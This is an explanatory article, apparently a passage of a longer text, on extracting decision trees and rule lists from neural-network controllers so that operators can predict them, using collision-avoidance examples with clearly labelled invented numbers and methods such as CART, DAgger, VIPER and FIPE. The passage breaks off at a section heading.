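# Decision trees and rules as descriptions of neural-network controllers for human operators

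## Surrogates, controllers and what an operator needs to predict

A decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions in which every route ends in an answer. People cannot read a neural network that steers an aircraft or a ship, but engineers can fit a readable tree to its behaviour and give it to the operators supervising the network to describe what it will do. The network still steers the vehicle, and in some situations its action differs from the tree's answer.

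A system's *state* is its current situation, such as its altitude, its speed and the position of other traffic. A *policy* maps each state to an action. The *controller* is the neural-network policy that runs the system, and a *surrogate* is a readable model that describes the controller by imitating it. *Extraction*, which many papers call distillation, means fitting a readable policy to the controller's choices.

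### A learned controller and its weights

Many neural controllers are trained by reinforcement learning. A program acts in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for its actions, and over many trials shifts towards actions that raise its *return*, the total reward over an episode. Hickling, Zenati and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications*, note that the learned strategy may match a human operator's or differ from it, for instance by taking risks that people would not. Operators therefore cannot safely predict what the controller will do from what they would do in its place.

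Other networks learn by copying a policy that engineers have computed in another way. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes VerticalCAS, a notional collision-avoidance system that draws loosely on an early prototype of ACAS X, the next-generation system for airliners. Its inputs are the relative altitude of the other aircraft (the intruder), the climb rate of the pilot's own aircraft, the seconds left until the two lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. Its nine advisories range from "clear of conflict" to an order to climb or descend at 2,500 feet per minute or more. Julian and Kochenderfer first computed a score for every advisory in every state of a grid, then trained nine small networks, one for each previous advisory, to reproduce the scores. The pilot sees the advisory with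 the highest score.

Each of these networks has three inputs, five hidden layers of 20 units and nine outputs. That makes 1,840 weights and 109 offsets per network, or 17,541 numbers across all nine, which is small by current standards. A pilot would still learn nothing from a full printout. Every unit in the first layer multiplies altitude, climb rate and time by its own weights, adds up the products, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs. No single weight stands for "intruder above", and changing one weight can shift the scores over a large part of the state space. Hickling and colleagues observe that engineers understand the mathematics but still can't foresee a decision without further analysis.

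The further analysis can take a lot of computation. Julian and Kochenderfer ran 32.8 million queries through a verification tool, taking 175 processor-hours, to establish which advisories the VerticalCAS networks could give in each of 3.65 million small cells of the state space. The output supports a safety proof, but it is no use to a pilot who wants to know what the system will do next.

### An invented controller and three ways to write it down

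A simpler, invented controller will serve for worked numbers. Nobody has built it, and every figure about it is made up. Its state has three parts: relative altitude (the intruder's altitude minus one's own, from −1,000 to +1,000 feet), own climb rate (from −2,500 to +2,500 feet per minute) and time to closest approach (from 0 to 40 seconds). The intruder flies level. A neural network reads the three numbers and picks one of three actions: climb, descend or no advice. Suppose that an engineer has extracted this tree from it:

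- Are there more than 30 seconds to closest approach? If yes, *no advice*.
- If not, is the intruder above? If it is level or below, *climb*.
- If it is above, is one's own aircraft climbing faster than 1,000 feet per minute? If yes, *climb*; if no, *descend*.

The tree has four end points, or *leaves*, and each leaf gives the action for all the states that reach it. For example, an intruder might be 300 feet above an aircraft that is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, with 20 seconds to go. Twenty is not more than 30, so the reader goes on to the second question. The intruder is above, which leads to the third question, and 1,500 exceeds 1,000, so the action is *climb*. This advice is reasonable because the aircraft will gain 500 feet in 20 seconds and pass 200 feet above the intruder's level, and a harder climb widens the gap.

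A rule list puts the same content in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies decides. If more than 30 seconds remain, the controller gives no advice; otherwise, if the intruder is level or below, it advises a climb; otherwise, if the aircraft's own climb rate is above 1,000, it advises a climb; otherwise, it advises a descent. The reader has no branches to follow but has to remember that each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones did.

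A programmatic policy is a short program, and a program can calculate:

```
gap = relative_altitude - climb_rate * time / 60
if time > 30:   no advice
elif gap > 0:   descend
else:           climb
```

Here *gap* is the relative altitude at closest approach if both aircraft continue as they are. For the state above it is 300 − 500 = −200 feet, so the intruder will be below and the program gives *climb*, as the tree does. The program requires the reader to do arithmetic, but it combines all three inputs in one line, whereas a tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate the relation in steps.

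### Describing the controller and replacing it

Suppose the intruder is 800 feet above the aircraft instead of 300, with everything else unchanged, and the invented network gives *descend*. The tree still gives *climb*, because it doesn't test how far above the intruder is. *Descend* is the better advice, because the aircraft would gain only 500 feet and pass 300 feet below the intruder, so a harder climb would reduce the separation. A pilot who has learned the tree would expect *climb* and receive *descend*.

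States like this make up the *divergence region*, where the surrogate and controller choose different actions. All other states make up the agreement region. The usual measure of agreement is *fidelity*, the share of states, under a stated distribution, in which the two choose the same action.

Now suppose that the engineers remove the network and let the tree issue the advice. With the intruder 800 feet above, the pilot predicts *climb* and the system advises *climb*. The advice is worse than before, but the pilot understands the system correctly because the tree is now the controller. A readable policy can therefore either describe a network that remains the controller or replace that network. It can be a false description only in the first case. In the second, it can still control badly, and a careless reader can still misread it. Hickling and colleagues make a related distinction between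 post-hoc explanations, which are derived from an already trained model, and intrinsic ones, where the model is readable from the start.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, explicitly want the tree as a description of the model. The user studies the tree, finds and fixes problems, and then deploys the original model, so performance does not suffer. As they acknowledge, this requires the tree to approximate the model well enough for the model's faults to show up in it. One of their examples is cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a controller moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Their seven-node tree reduces to one rule: push right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071. The tree would be a worse controller than the network, with an estimated reward of 152.3 against 200. But Bastani and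 colleagues judge a tree as an interpretation by how closely it approximates the model, even when the model performs badly.

They also noticed that the rule was lopsided, and an animation of the simulation showed why. The cart drifts left at the start, so training had barely explored the states in which it moves right. This finding is useful to a developer, who can train more on those states, but less useful to the operator of a finished system.

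The idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. In the 1990s researchers were extracting rules from trained neural networks, most of them classifiers. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik's TREPAN, the best-known method of that time, generated inputs, recorded the network's outputs and grew a decision tree from them. Bastani and colleagues also used only the model's outputs, and they extended the approach to learned control policies. VIPER, a 2018 algorithm designed for such policies, followed soon after.

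### What the operator has to do

An operator's simplest prediction task is to anticipate the controller's next action, and the VerticalCAS work illustrates why this could matter. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that their system always avoids a near-collision (less than 100 feet of vertical and 500 feet of horizontal separation) if the pilot responds at once and accelerates within set limits. The guarantee failed when they allowed a delay of up to three seconds. A pilot told to descend could still be climbing and end up above the intruder. The system would then reverse its advice and tell the pilot to keep climbing, but by then the pilot would have begun the earlier descent. They fixed this by adding a penalty that stops the system from reversing its advice more than once. A pilot who anticipated the reversal might also react faster. This is a guess that they did not test, but a description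 for operators has to provide this kind of benefit.

An explanation of a network can be accurate without helping an operator predict what the network will do. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 units to steer one simulated aircraft round a no-fly zone. At each step the aircraft turns five degrees left or right, or holds its heading. They explain the network with a saliency map, a bar chart of how strongly its best score reacts to each input. When the aircraft is close to the zone, the zone's coordinates dominate the chart. An air traffic controller can see from this that the zone matters at that moment, but not which way the aircraft will turn. The main argument for using a decision tree is that it does give the turn.

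The operator also needs to recognise abnormal actions, which requires a standard of what is normal, and a rough standard can mislead. In one slice of the VerticalCAS policy, the aircraft is descending at 900 feet per minute under an earlier order to descend. The networks tend to strengthen that order, but when the intruder is well below, they reverse it to a strong climb. A pilot who knew only the tendency could take the reversal for a malfunction. A surrogate tree can cause similar confusion. If the display reads *descend* where the tree gives *climb*, either the controller has failed or the state lies in the region where the tree and the network diverge, and the operator cannot tell which from the tree. Agreement between the display and the tree is only weak evidence that the action is correct, since a faithful tree also copies the network's mistakes.

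Deciding whether to take over requires even more knowledge. Taking over means disregarding an advisory system's advice or overriding a system that acts by itself. In both cases the operator has to know what the controller will do if left alone, what will result, and whether the alternative is better. A surrogate helps only with the first of these, and an error there can have serious consequences. In the invented example of the intruder 800 feet above, a pilot who trusts the tree over the display and climbs at 2,500 feet per minute gains about 833 feet in the 20 seconds and meets the intruder at almost exactly the same altitude.

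The last of the four tasks is learning the system in training. It is the only one that leaves time to read a whole tree, and it affects the other three because in flight the operator relies on memory.

### What EASA asks of an explanation

In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations, including what explanations are for. It defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, at a suitable level of detail and time, on how an application produces its results.

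Issue 02 separates two audiences for explanations. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators want detail about the model's inner workings: causal links between input and output, bias in the data, and regions of the input space where the model performs poorly. For end users such as flight crew and air traffic controllers, EASA lists the purposes as building trust, anticipating the system's behaviour and understanding its actions. Issue 02 also distinguishes explanations of the whole model, which it intends for developers and investigators, from explanations of a single output, which it considers potentially useful to everyone. A complete surrogate tree explains the whole model and so suits developers and investigators, while the path of one state through the tree explains a single output and may also be useful to end users.

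EASA recognises "latent explainability", the knowledge about a system that users gain in training and later use to interpret its actions themselves. It sees no need for, or benefit from, real-time explanations in time-critical situations. An advisory with 20 seconds to run seems to qualify as time-critical, so for a controller like the invented one, the whole tree could still be useful, but probably mainly in training.

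Under EASA's objectives for end users, the applicant (the company seeking approval) should present explanations clearly and unambiguously, make them relevant enough for the user to judge whether a decision is appropriate, and fit their detail to the user's expertise and available time. EASA acknowledges that choosing the level of detail involves a trade-off, since a long explanation takes more attention and a terse one may leave the user without understanding. The same trade-off applies to choosing the size of a decision tree.

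All of this is provisional. EASA presents Issue 02 as a first set of objectives, not as definitive guidance, and leaves reinforcement learning to a later edition. The draft of that edition, Proposed Issue 03, adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. EASA (2026) opened it for comment in June, and comments closed on 12 August. It is still listed as proposed in a paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. In the same paper, EASA warns that operators may over-trust or under-trust a system's outputs, and includes limitations and assumptions among the things users need to understand. EASA also proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, in response to the EU's AI Act, in a notice of proposed amendment dated November 2025.

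The most important objective for surrogates is EXP-17 of Issue 02, under which the applicant should ensure that the explanation is valid for each output relevant to the user's task. EASA suggests ways to meet most of the neighbouring objectives on clarity, detail and timing, but none for this one. The objective is demanding because it applies to each output separately. A tree that matches the controller in most states would still fall short in the state with the intruder 800 feet above.

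## How a decision tree is extracted from a neural controller

To extract a decision tree, an engineer runs the controller in a simulator, records each state with the action the network chose, and fits a tree to these pairs. Papers usually call the network the teacher, expert or oracle, and the tree the student. A tree small enough to read will make some mistakes. Extraction methods differ mainly in which states they record and which mistakes they are designed to avoid most.

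### Recording the controller and fitting the tree

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) is a recent example of the plain method. It uses 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes, and each state consists of 50 numbers. The fitting algorithm is CART (classification and regression trees), which Leo Breiman and three co-authors published in 1984 and which most extraction methods still use.

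CART starts with all the records in one group and looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates the actions. For each input, it tries every threshold that would divide the records differently. It compares the questions by how mixed the resulting groups are. A common measure of this is Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the actions in a group. This equals the probability that two random draws from the group show different actions, so a group with only one action has an impurity of 0.

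Suppose the invented collision-avoidance controller has supplied 100 records, of which 40 show no advice, 35 show *climb* and 25 show *descend*. The impurity is 1 − (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25²) = 0.655. The table below shows how two candidate questions would divide the records. The last column gives the average impurity of the two new groups, weighted by their size.

| Question (invented data) | Records with "yes" | Records with "no" | Impurity afterwards |
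|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 seconds left? | 40 no advice | 35 climb, 25 descend | 0.292 |
| Intruder above? | 20 no advice, 5 climb, 25 descend | 20 no advice, 30 climb | 0.530 |

CART chooses the question about time, then repeats the search inside each new group. The 40 records with more than 30 seconds left need no further splitting. CART splits the other 60 by whether the intruder is above, which separates 30 records that all show *climb* from a group of 5 climbs and 25 descents. It then divides that mixed group with a question about the aircraft's own climb rate, which completes the invented four-leaf tree.

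Counting errors would be a worse way to choose questions than Gini impurity. Suppose a question splits a group of 80 climbs and 20 descents into 50 climbs on one side and 30 climbs with 20 descents on the other. *Climb* is still the majority on both sides, so the tree makes 20 errors both before and after the split, even though one side is now pure. Gini impurity, however, falls from 0.32 to 0.24. When no available question changes the majority, all of them leave the same number of errors and the choice is arbitrary. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) call this the node-splitting degradation problem in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, and avoid it by using entropy, another measure of mixture that behaves much like Gini impurity here.

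CART never goes back to change an earlier question, so its tree is not necessarily the best one of its size. It stops when it reaches a limit on depth or number of leaves, or when nothing is left to separate. The multi-agent trees of 2026 have about 1,800 questions per agent at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20, far more than an operator could learn. A smaller tree has to put states with different actions into the same leaf, and the leaf gives the most common action among its records.

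Some controllers choose actions at random, with probabilities that the network computes, so the recorded action for a given state can vary. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) sampled three actions for each state, so one state could have conflicting labels. A tree with 100 leaves matched the network's most probable action in 78.3% of test states. A random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 much larger trees, matched it in only 63.3%, possibly because it averaged over the conflicting labels while the small tree learned the dominant action. For a description, it seems simpler to record the most probable action instead of sampling.

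### When the tree acts for itself

This method of fitting a tree is called behaviour cloning. The tree can match the controller in nearly every recorded state and still fail when it takes control, because the records contain only the states that the controller reached. Suppose the invented controller always separates the two aircraft early, so that no record shows the intruder 50 feet away with eight seconds left. One wrong answer from the tree may bring the aircraft into that state. The tree's next answer may well be wrong too, because it comes from a leaf that CART fitted to different situations.

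*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies the problem. If the student errs in a share ε of the states that the expert visits, an episode lasts T steps, and the loss at each step is at most 1, the student's extra loss can reach T²ε. The student can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, with a chance of about ε at each, and all the remaining steps, up to T of them, may then go wrong. With an error rate of 1% and 40 steps, the worst case is 16, whereas 40 independent chances of 1% would produce an average of only 0.4 mistakes. The paper also cites an example in which each prediction becomes an input to the next, and its formula gives about 6.4 expected mistakes for the same error rate and length.

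In two video games, programs trained to imitate an expert failed in situations missing from the expert's records. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a program learned to steer by imitating a human's laps on a track that floats in space. Training on more laps did not make it fall off less often, because the human's laps were all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the program often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning algorithm, always jumped from some distance away, so its records did not include standing right next to one.

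Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. For a tree and a neural controller it works like this:

1. Run the controller, record its states and actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Let the tree control the simulator and record the states that it reaches.
3. Query the controller in each of these states, and store the state with the controller's action instead of the tree's.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and fit a new tree to the whole collection.
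5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the tree that does best in validation.

In early rounds the engineer may let the controller make some of the decisions, so that a poor first tree does not fill the records with irrelevant states. The relabelling in step 3 takes little effort when the expert is a network, because a network can output an action for any state at any time. After 15 rounds, DAgger's policy never fell off the kart track. SMILe, an earlier iterative method, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In the Mario game, DAgger's player travelled about 3,000 units on average, in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

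DAgger's bound is roughly uTε instead of T²ε. Here ε is the best available policy's error on the collected states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can quickly correct a mistake, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T when one wrong action ruins the rest of the episode, and the bound is then no better than before.

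Later comparisons mostly support DAgger. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) reports that cloning was an inefficient way to obtain small policies in the environments tested. Students trained with DAgger or a variant almost always matched their experts on simple control tasks, but on average fell short in simulated robotics and Atari games. These results are based on reward, though, which measures only how well the student controls.

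A surrogate never controls anything outside the simulator, so it may not need DAgger. Plain recording samples exactly the states that occur when the network is in charge (the operating distribution), and these are the states an operator meets. Li and colleagues object that DAgger's extra data can include states that the teacher would never encounter but that still affect the structure of the tree. If a tree has only ten leaves, using one for recovery from the tree's own mistakes leaves nine to describe the network. However, an operator who takes over and then hands back control may leave the aircraft in a state that the network would not have reached alone, where a description is especially useful. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) does use DAgger for a tree that only explains an agent, with states from both the agent and the tree. A reasonable compromise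 might be to collect extra states by simulating handovers and disturbances rather than the tree's errors, though none of these papers tests it.

### VIPER and the cost of a wrong action

DAgger treats all disagreements between the tree and the network alike. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which gives more weight to states where a mistake has worse consequences. VIPER was meant to produce trees that could replace networks, because a computer can check a tree's safety far more easily than a network's.

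VIPER relies on two quantities that many reinforcement-learning programs compute anyway. Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and letting the controller decide everything after that. V(s) is the return to expect if the controller also decides in s, so it equals Q for the controller's own action. The gap between V(s) and Q(s, a) is therefore the price of doing a once instead of what the controller would do. VIPER takes the largest such gap as the weight of a state:

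```
weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a
```

The procedure has the same outline as DAgger:

1. Run the controller for a set number of episodes and record the states with its actions.
2. Add these pairs to the collection, which is empty at the start.
3. Draw a new training set from the collection, choosing each pair with a probability proportional to the weight of its state.
4. Fit a tree to this training set with CART.
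5. Let the new tree control the simulator for the same number of episodes, label the states with the controller's actions, and return to step 2.
6. After the planned number of rounds, compare all the trees and keep the best.

Sampling states more often when mistakes there do more harm has the same effect, on average, as giving errors in those states more weight, and it requires no change to CART. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025), which adapts the method to teams of agents, describes the last step as testing each tree on additional episodes.

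Two invented states show how strong the weighting can be. In the first, a close encounter, the aircraft flies level, the intruder is 250 feet above it and 10 seconds remain. The invented network outputs *descend*. Climbing at 1,500 feet per minute would bring the aircraft to the intruder's altitude in that time. The invented Q-values are −1 for *descend*, −100 for *climb* and −20 for no advice. V is the Q-value of the network's own action, −1, so the weight is −1 − (−100) = 99.

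In the other state the intruder is far off, 900 feet below, with 25 seconds left, and the network gives no advice. The Q-values are −1 for no advice, −2 for *descend* and −1.5 for *climb*, so the weight is −1 − (−2) = 1. If the collection contains only these two states, in equal numbers, 100 draws will yield about 99 copies of the close encounter and one of the distant intruder. The distant intruder will be missing from more than a third of such samples (0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%).

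CART will therefore use its limited number of questions to classify the close encounter correctly. Adding a question for the distant intruder would do little to improve the weighted fit, and the four-leaf tree gives *climb* for that state because fewer than 30 seconds remain and the intruder is below. If the distant intruder appeared 99 times as often in the collection as the close encounter, its frequency would offset its lower weight and the two states would have equal influence.

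Many controllers have no Q-function. Policy-gradient training methods, such as the widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), produce a probability for each action instead. For these controllers, Bastani and colleagues replace Q with the logarithm of the probability. They justify this with a version of reinforcement-learning theory in which better actions are exponentially more likely. If a network gives its three actions probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the weight is the logarithm of 98, about 4.6. If the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the weight is about 0.3.

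This substitute measures the network's confidence in its choice of action, which may be high even when the choice matters little. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) instead uses the margin between the network's two highest-scoring actions as the weight. For probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, that margin is zero, while the formula of Bastani and colleagues gives about 3.2. The label "VIPER" in a table of results may therefore refer to rather different weightings.

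### What the theory covers

Bastani and colleagues first prove a result for Q-DAgger, the general algorithm on which they based VIPER. When the student's own actions determine which states it reaches, the expected sum of V(s) minus Q(s, student's action) over an episode is exactly the return that the student loses compared with the controller. With enough rounds, at least one of Q-DAgger's policies therefore loses no more than about T times the training loss, plus a term that grows very slowly. The bound doesn't need DAgger's separate factor u because the weights already account for how much a mistake reduces the return. A student that is accurate in the critical states, where a wrong action greatly reduces the return, gets a good bound even if it makes many mistakes elsewhere.

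The proof requires a learner whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Such learners exist for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one. The loss of a decision tree is not convex, and Bastani and colleagues state that no algorithm with the necessary guarantee exists for trees. VIPER follows the same procedure but trains its trees with CART, a heuristic, so the theorem does not apply to them.

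Another obstacle is the number of rounds required, which grows with the square of the largest weight and the square of the episode length. For a largest weight of 99 and an episode of 40 steps, it is about 15.7 million before constants and logarithmic factors, whereas Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds on Pong.

Even where the theorem holds, it limits lost return rather than disagreement with the controller, and an example from the same paper shows how much the two can differ. A controller gets a large reward by moving left along a line of states and turning down at one particular place. With an episode length of 30, it earns 30. A policy that always goes left differs from the controller in one state, misses the turn and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right differs in every state but one, and reaches another reward worth between 29 and 30. The policy that always goes right therefore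 nearly matches the controller's return, but as a description it would mislead an operator at nearly every step. The policy that always goes left would describe the controller correctly except at the turn that matters most.

### VIPER's results and later attempts to repeat them

VIPER extracted a 769-node tree for Atari Pong that won every round, for the maximum score of 21. The tree's input was a few numbers for the positions and movements of the ball and paddle, instead of the full screen. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. Bastani and colleagues attribute the difference to the priority VIPER gives to critical states. The difference is the strongest evidence for this weighting, since a smaller tree is easier to verify and presumably to read.

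A tree with three nodes (one question and two leaves) was enough for a perfect score on a version of cart-pole. A tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions, needed 9,757 nodes to reach a return of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

A 31-node tree extracted from a network for a simplified Pong played perfectly in trials. A verification program then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The trials had not revealed this fault, and the original network did not have it. An engineer who took the tree as a description of the network would have wrongly attributed the fault to the network.

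*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared DAgger with Q-DAgger on the original Atari Pong, whereas Bastani and colleagues had used their own implementation of the game. Trees of equal size scored about the same on average, which contradicts the claim that weighting makes trees smaller. The 2024 paper suggests possible reasons, including a poorly estimated Q-function, trees that test combinations of inputs, and a limit on leaves instead of depth.

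*DiPRL* (2026), a paper on learning short programs as policies, applied VIPER to PPO networks. The trees matched the networks on cart-pole but scored 0.55 to the networks' 0.97 on DoorKey, a task of fetching a key to open a door, and 164 to their 283 on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) offers a general explanation. A small tree that imitates a complex policy may use its few questions ineffectively, and optimising the tree directly, without a teacher, sometimes works better.

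### Disagreements that cost nothing and still surprise

The tree's error about the distant intruder lowers the return by 0.5, from −1 to −1.5. If the tree replaced the network, the pilot would get an unnecessary but nearly harmless order to climb. If the tree serves as a description, the pilot expects an order to climb and the display gives none. The pilot may conclude that the system has failed to detect the intruder, or may climb without being told to. The effect of a wrong expectation depends on how the operator responds, which Q-values do not include because they assume that the controller chooses every action after the one deviating action.

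*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the same gap between outcome and behaviour in a simulated control task with continuous actions. The tree completed all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes. But the network varied its force smoothly, while the tree, which has one fixed force per leaf, switched rapidly between extremes. An operator who used the tree to predict the network's behaviour would wrongly expect the same rapid switching.

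VIPER's weighting still has some value for a description, because an operator's false expectation in a close encounter is probably more dangerous than one about a distant intruder. Weighting each state by the harm that an operator's wrong prediction could do there would be more useful, but it would require a model of the operator, and VIPER models only the controller.

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to teams of agents, each controlled by a neural network. The paper's simpler method, IVIPER, extracts one tree at a time and treats the other agents as part of the environment. MAVIPER grows all the trees together, level by level. It predicts what the other trees will do once complete, and discards a training record if too few of them would choose the right action. In a game where two defenders must cover two targets, each MAVIPER tree focused on a different target,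 whereas both IVIPER trees focused mostly on the same one. When only one agent used its MAVIPER tree, with a maximum depth of 6, the team kept more than 75% of its original performance in all three test environments.

Discarding those records makes sense for Milani and colleagues because they intend to deploy the trees. When the trees serve as a surrogate for the neural controllers, however, discarding the records removes from training the states in which the trees describe the team poorly.

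### Optimising return or optimising agreement

Dpic, a method by Li and colleagues, accounts for return more fully than VIPER does. In the close encounter, VIPER gives any mistake a weight of 99, although giving no advice would reduce the expected return by only 19. Dpic bases the penalty on the action the tree gives. The penalty is the negative of the *advantage*, Q(s, a) minus V(s), so in the close encounter it is 0 for *descend*, 19 for no advice and 99 for *climb*. Dpic replaces CART's usual measure of mixture with one based on these penalties, and each leaf takes the action with the lowest total penalty.

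The criterion comes from policy improvement, a branch of reinforcement-learning theory that predicts the return of a new policy from the advantages of its actions under the old one. An exact prediction requires the states the new policy would visit. Li and colleagues use the teacher's states instead, which avoids DAgger's extra rounds but is accurate only if the tree behaves much like the teacher, and small trees often don't. On cart-pole, where the teacher scored 200, a three-node Dpic tree averaged 17.8 and a cloned tree of the same size averaged 175.7.

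Li and colleagues therefore added the same penalty, α, to every disagreement with the teacher, regardless of how much return it lost. At seven nodes the penalised version scored 194.0, against 112.5 without the penalty, 167.8 for cloning and 181.2 for a VIPER variant that used only the teacher's states. As α rises the method approaches plain imitation, so an engineer could in principle raise α to favour a tree that describes the teacher well over one that controls well. Li and colleagues tried values from 0.02 to 0.15 and selected the one with the highest return. At α = 0.1, the total penalty for the tree's *climb* for the distant intruder would be 0.6 instead of 0.5, which is unlikely to change much.

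Across three classic control tasks and six tree sizes, one of the four proposed versions had the best return in 15 of 18 comparisons. However, there were only three rival methods, and one of them barely learned. On Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link arm, the teacher network scored −102.0, while cloned trees of every size did better, scoring between −82 and −94. If the difference isn't due to chance, these trees must act differently from the network in ways that affect the return. That is a defect in a surrogate, which is meant to describe the network, although it would be welcome in a replacement.

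Li and colleagues' most relevant result for description comes from Pong, with trees limited to a size of 80. They measured the statistical distance between the distributions of states that the tree and the teacher visit, which is zero if the two are the same. The distance was 0.0871 for Dpic combined with the teacher-only variant of VIPER and 0.3445 for standard VIPER, at a comparable score. VIPER with neither Dpic nor the extra rounds scored −7.6 instead of 21. A return-based criterion can therefore bring the states a tree visits closer to those the teacher visits. But an operator has to predict the teacher's action in each state, and a tree that visits similar states may still choose different actions.

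Li and colleagues also examined which inputs the trees used in a commercial fighting game. The Dpic tree relied on the stage of the current combination of blows, while the cloned tree relied on more basic facts such as distance. They consider the Dpic tree more reasonable, given how the game works. It may be, but a sensible-looking tree could also describe a good strategy that the network doesn't follow.

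Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) argue in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* that VIPER's loss favours reward over consistency with the network, and that an explanation is useless whenever the tree and the network disagree. This is fair, but the preference for reward takes effect only when the tree is too small to match the network everywhere, as any readable tree of a complex controller will be. VIPER's loss is zero wherever the tree agrees with the network, so a tree of unlimited size could minimise the loss by matching the network everywhere.

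Their method, FIPE, subtracts a fidelity penalty from the return. The penalty is a coefficient multiplied by the squared difference between the probabilities that the network and the tree give to an action. A complete disagreement about the distant intruder is therefore penalized as much as one about the close encounter. They approximate the calculation because doing it exactly is too hard in complex tasks. After each round, the program estimates the return minus the penalty from a batch of episodes and keeps the new tree only if it scores higher than the old one. A small test after every round and a ranking of at most ten trees replace VIPER's final comparison of all the trees.

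Liu and colleagues tested it in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which the controller commands several units at once. The table gives results for battles of three marines against three and eight against eight. Agreement is the average fidelity over the test episodes. In the last row, a support vector machine replaces the tree. This classifier separates actions by weighted sums of the inputs and is much harder to read than a tree.

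| Student | Wins, 3 marines | Agreement, 3 marines | Wins, 8 marines | Agreement, 8 marines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger tree | 77.2% | 71.7% | 22.8% | 76.7% |
| VIPER tree | 77.8% | 66.0% | 0.7% | 76.5% |
| FIPE tree | 87.7% | 89.3% | 24.0% | 79.1% |
| FIPE support vector machine | 86.2% | 90.3% | 78.8% | 76.9% |

With three marines, VIPER won about as often as DAgger but agreed with the network less, as expected if weighting mistakes by their consequences reduces agreement. FIPE won more often than either and agreed with the network more. Its agreement was more than 20 points higher than VIPER's, which is the best evidence here that making fidelity an explicit goal helps. With eight marines, that gain shrank to between two and three points. The VIPER and DAgger trees agreed with the network almost equally often in the larger battle, yet one won 0.7% of its battles and the other 22.8%.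 A support vector machine with the same level of agreement won 78.8%. The three models evidently made their mistakes in different states. Even the FIPE tree would mispredict about one in five of the network's actions in the larger battle.

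## Rules, programs, linear leaves and local trees

Better training data cannot remove every error from an extracted tree, because some errors come from the form of its questions. Each question in a CART tree compares one input with one number. On a chart with climb rate along the bottom and the intruder's altitude up the side, such a question is a vertical or horizontal line. A tree can therefore only approximate a slanted boundary, using a staircase of short lines. Other readable forms can follow the slant, but they take more effort to understand.

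### The cost of a staircase

Suppose the invented network chooses between *climb* and *descend* exactly as the short program does when 20 seconds are left. An aircraft climbs a third as far in 20 seconds as in a minute, so the boundary between the two actions is where the relative altitude in feet equals a third of the climb rate in feet per minute. At a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute, the boundary is at 500 feet.

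If all altitudes and climb rates are equally common, a tree that tests only whether the intruder is above disagrees with the network in 20.8% of these states. Splitting the climb rates into k equal bands, each with its own altitude threshold, divides the disagreement by k but takes 2k leaves. Ten bands (20 leaves) reduce it to 2.1%, and 20 bands (40 leaves) to 1.0%. With 10 seconds left, the boundary has half the slope, so the tree also needs a new set of altitude thresholds for each band of time. The remaining errors all lie close to the boundary, where the two aircraft are heading for nearly the same altitude.

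Real networks have slanted boundaries too. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* plots the choices of a network trained on Pong, and some of the boundaries are diagonal. On the Atari games in that study, trees whose questions each involve a single input scored far below the networks, even at the largest sizes tested. VIPER's 769-node tree shows that such questions can be enough on a different implementation of Pong.

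Continuous commands cause a similar problem in the output. Each leaf holds one fixed number, so the tree turns a smooth command into a series of jumps. A tree of depth 7 has at most 128 leaves and can therefore issue at most 128 different forces.

### One well-chosen input

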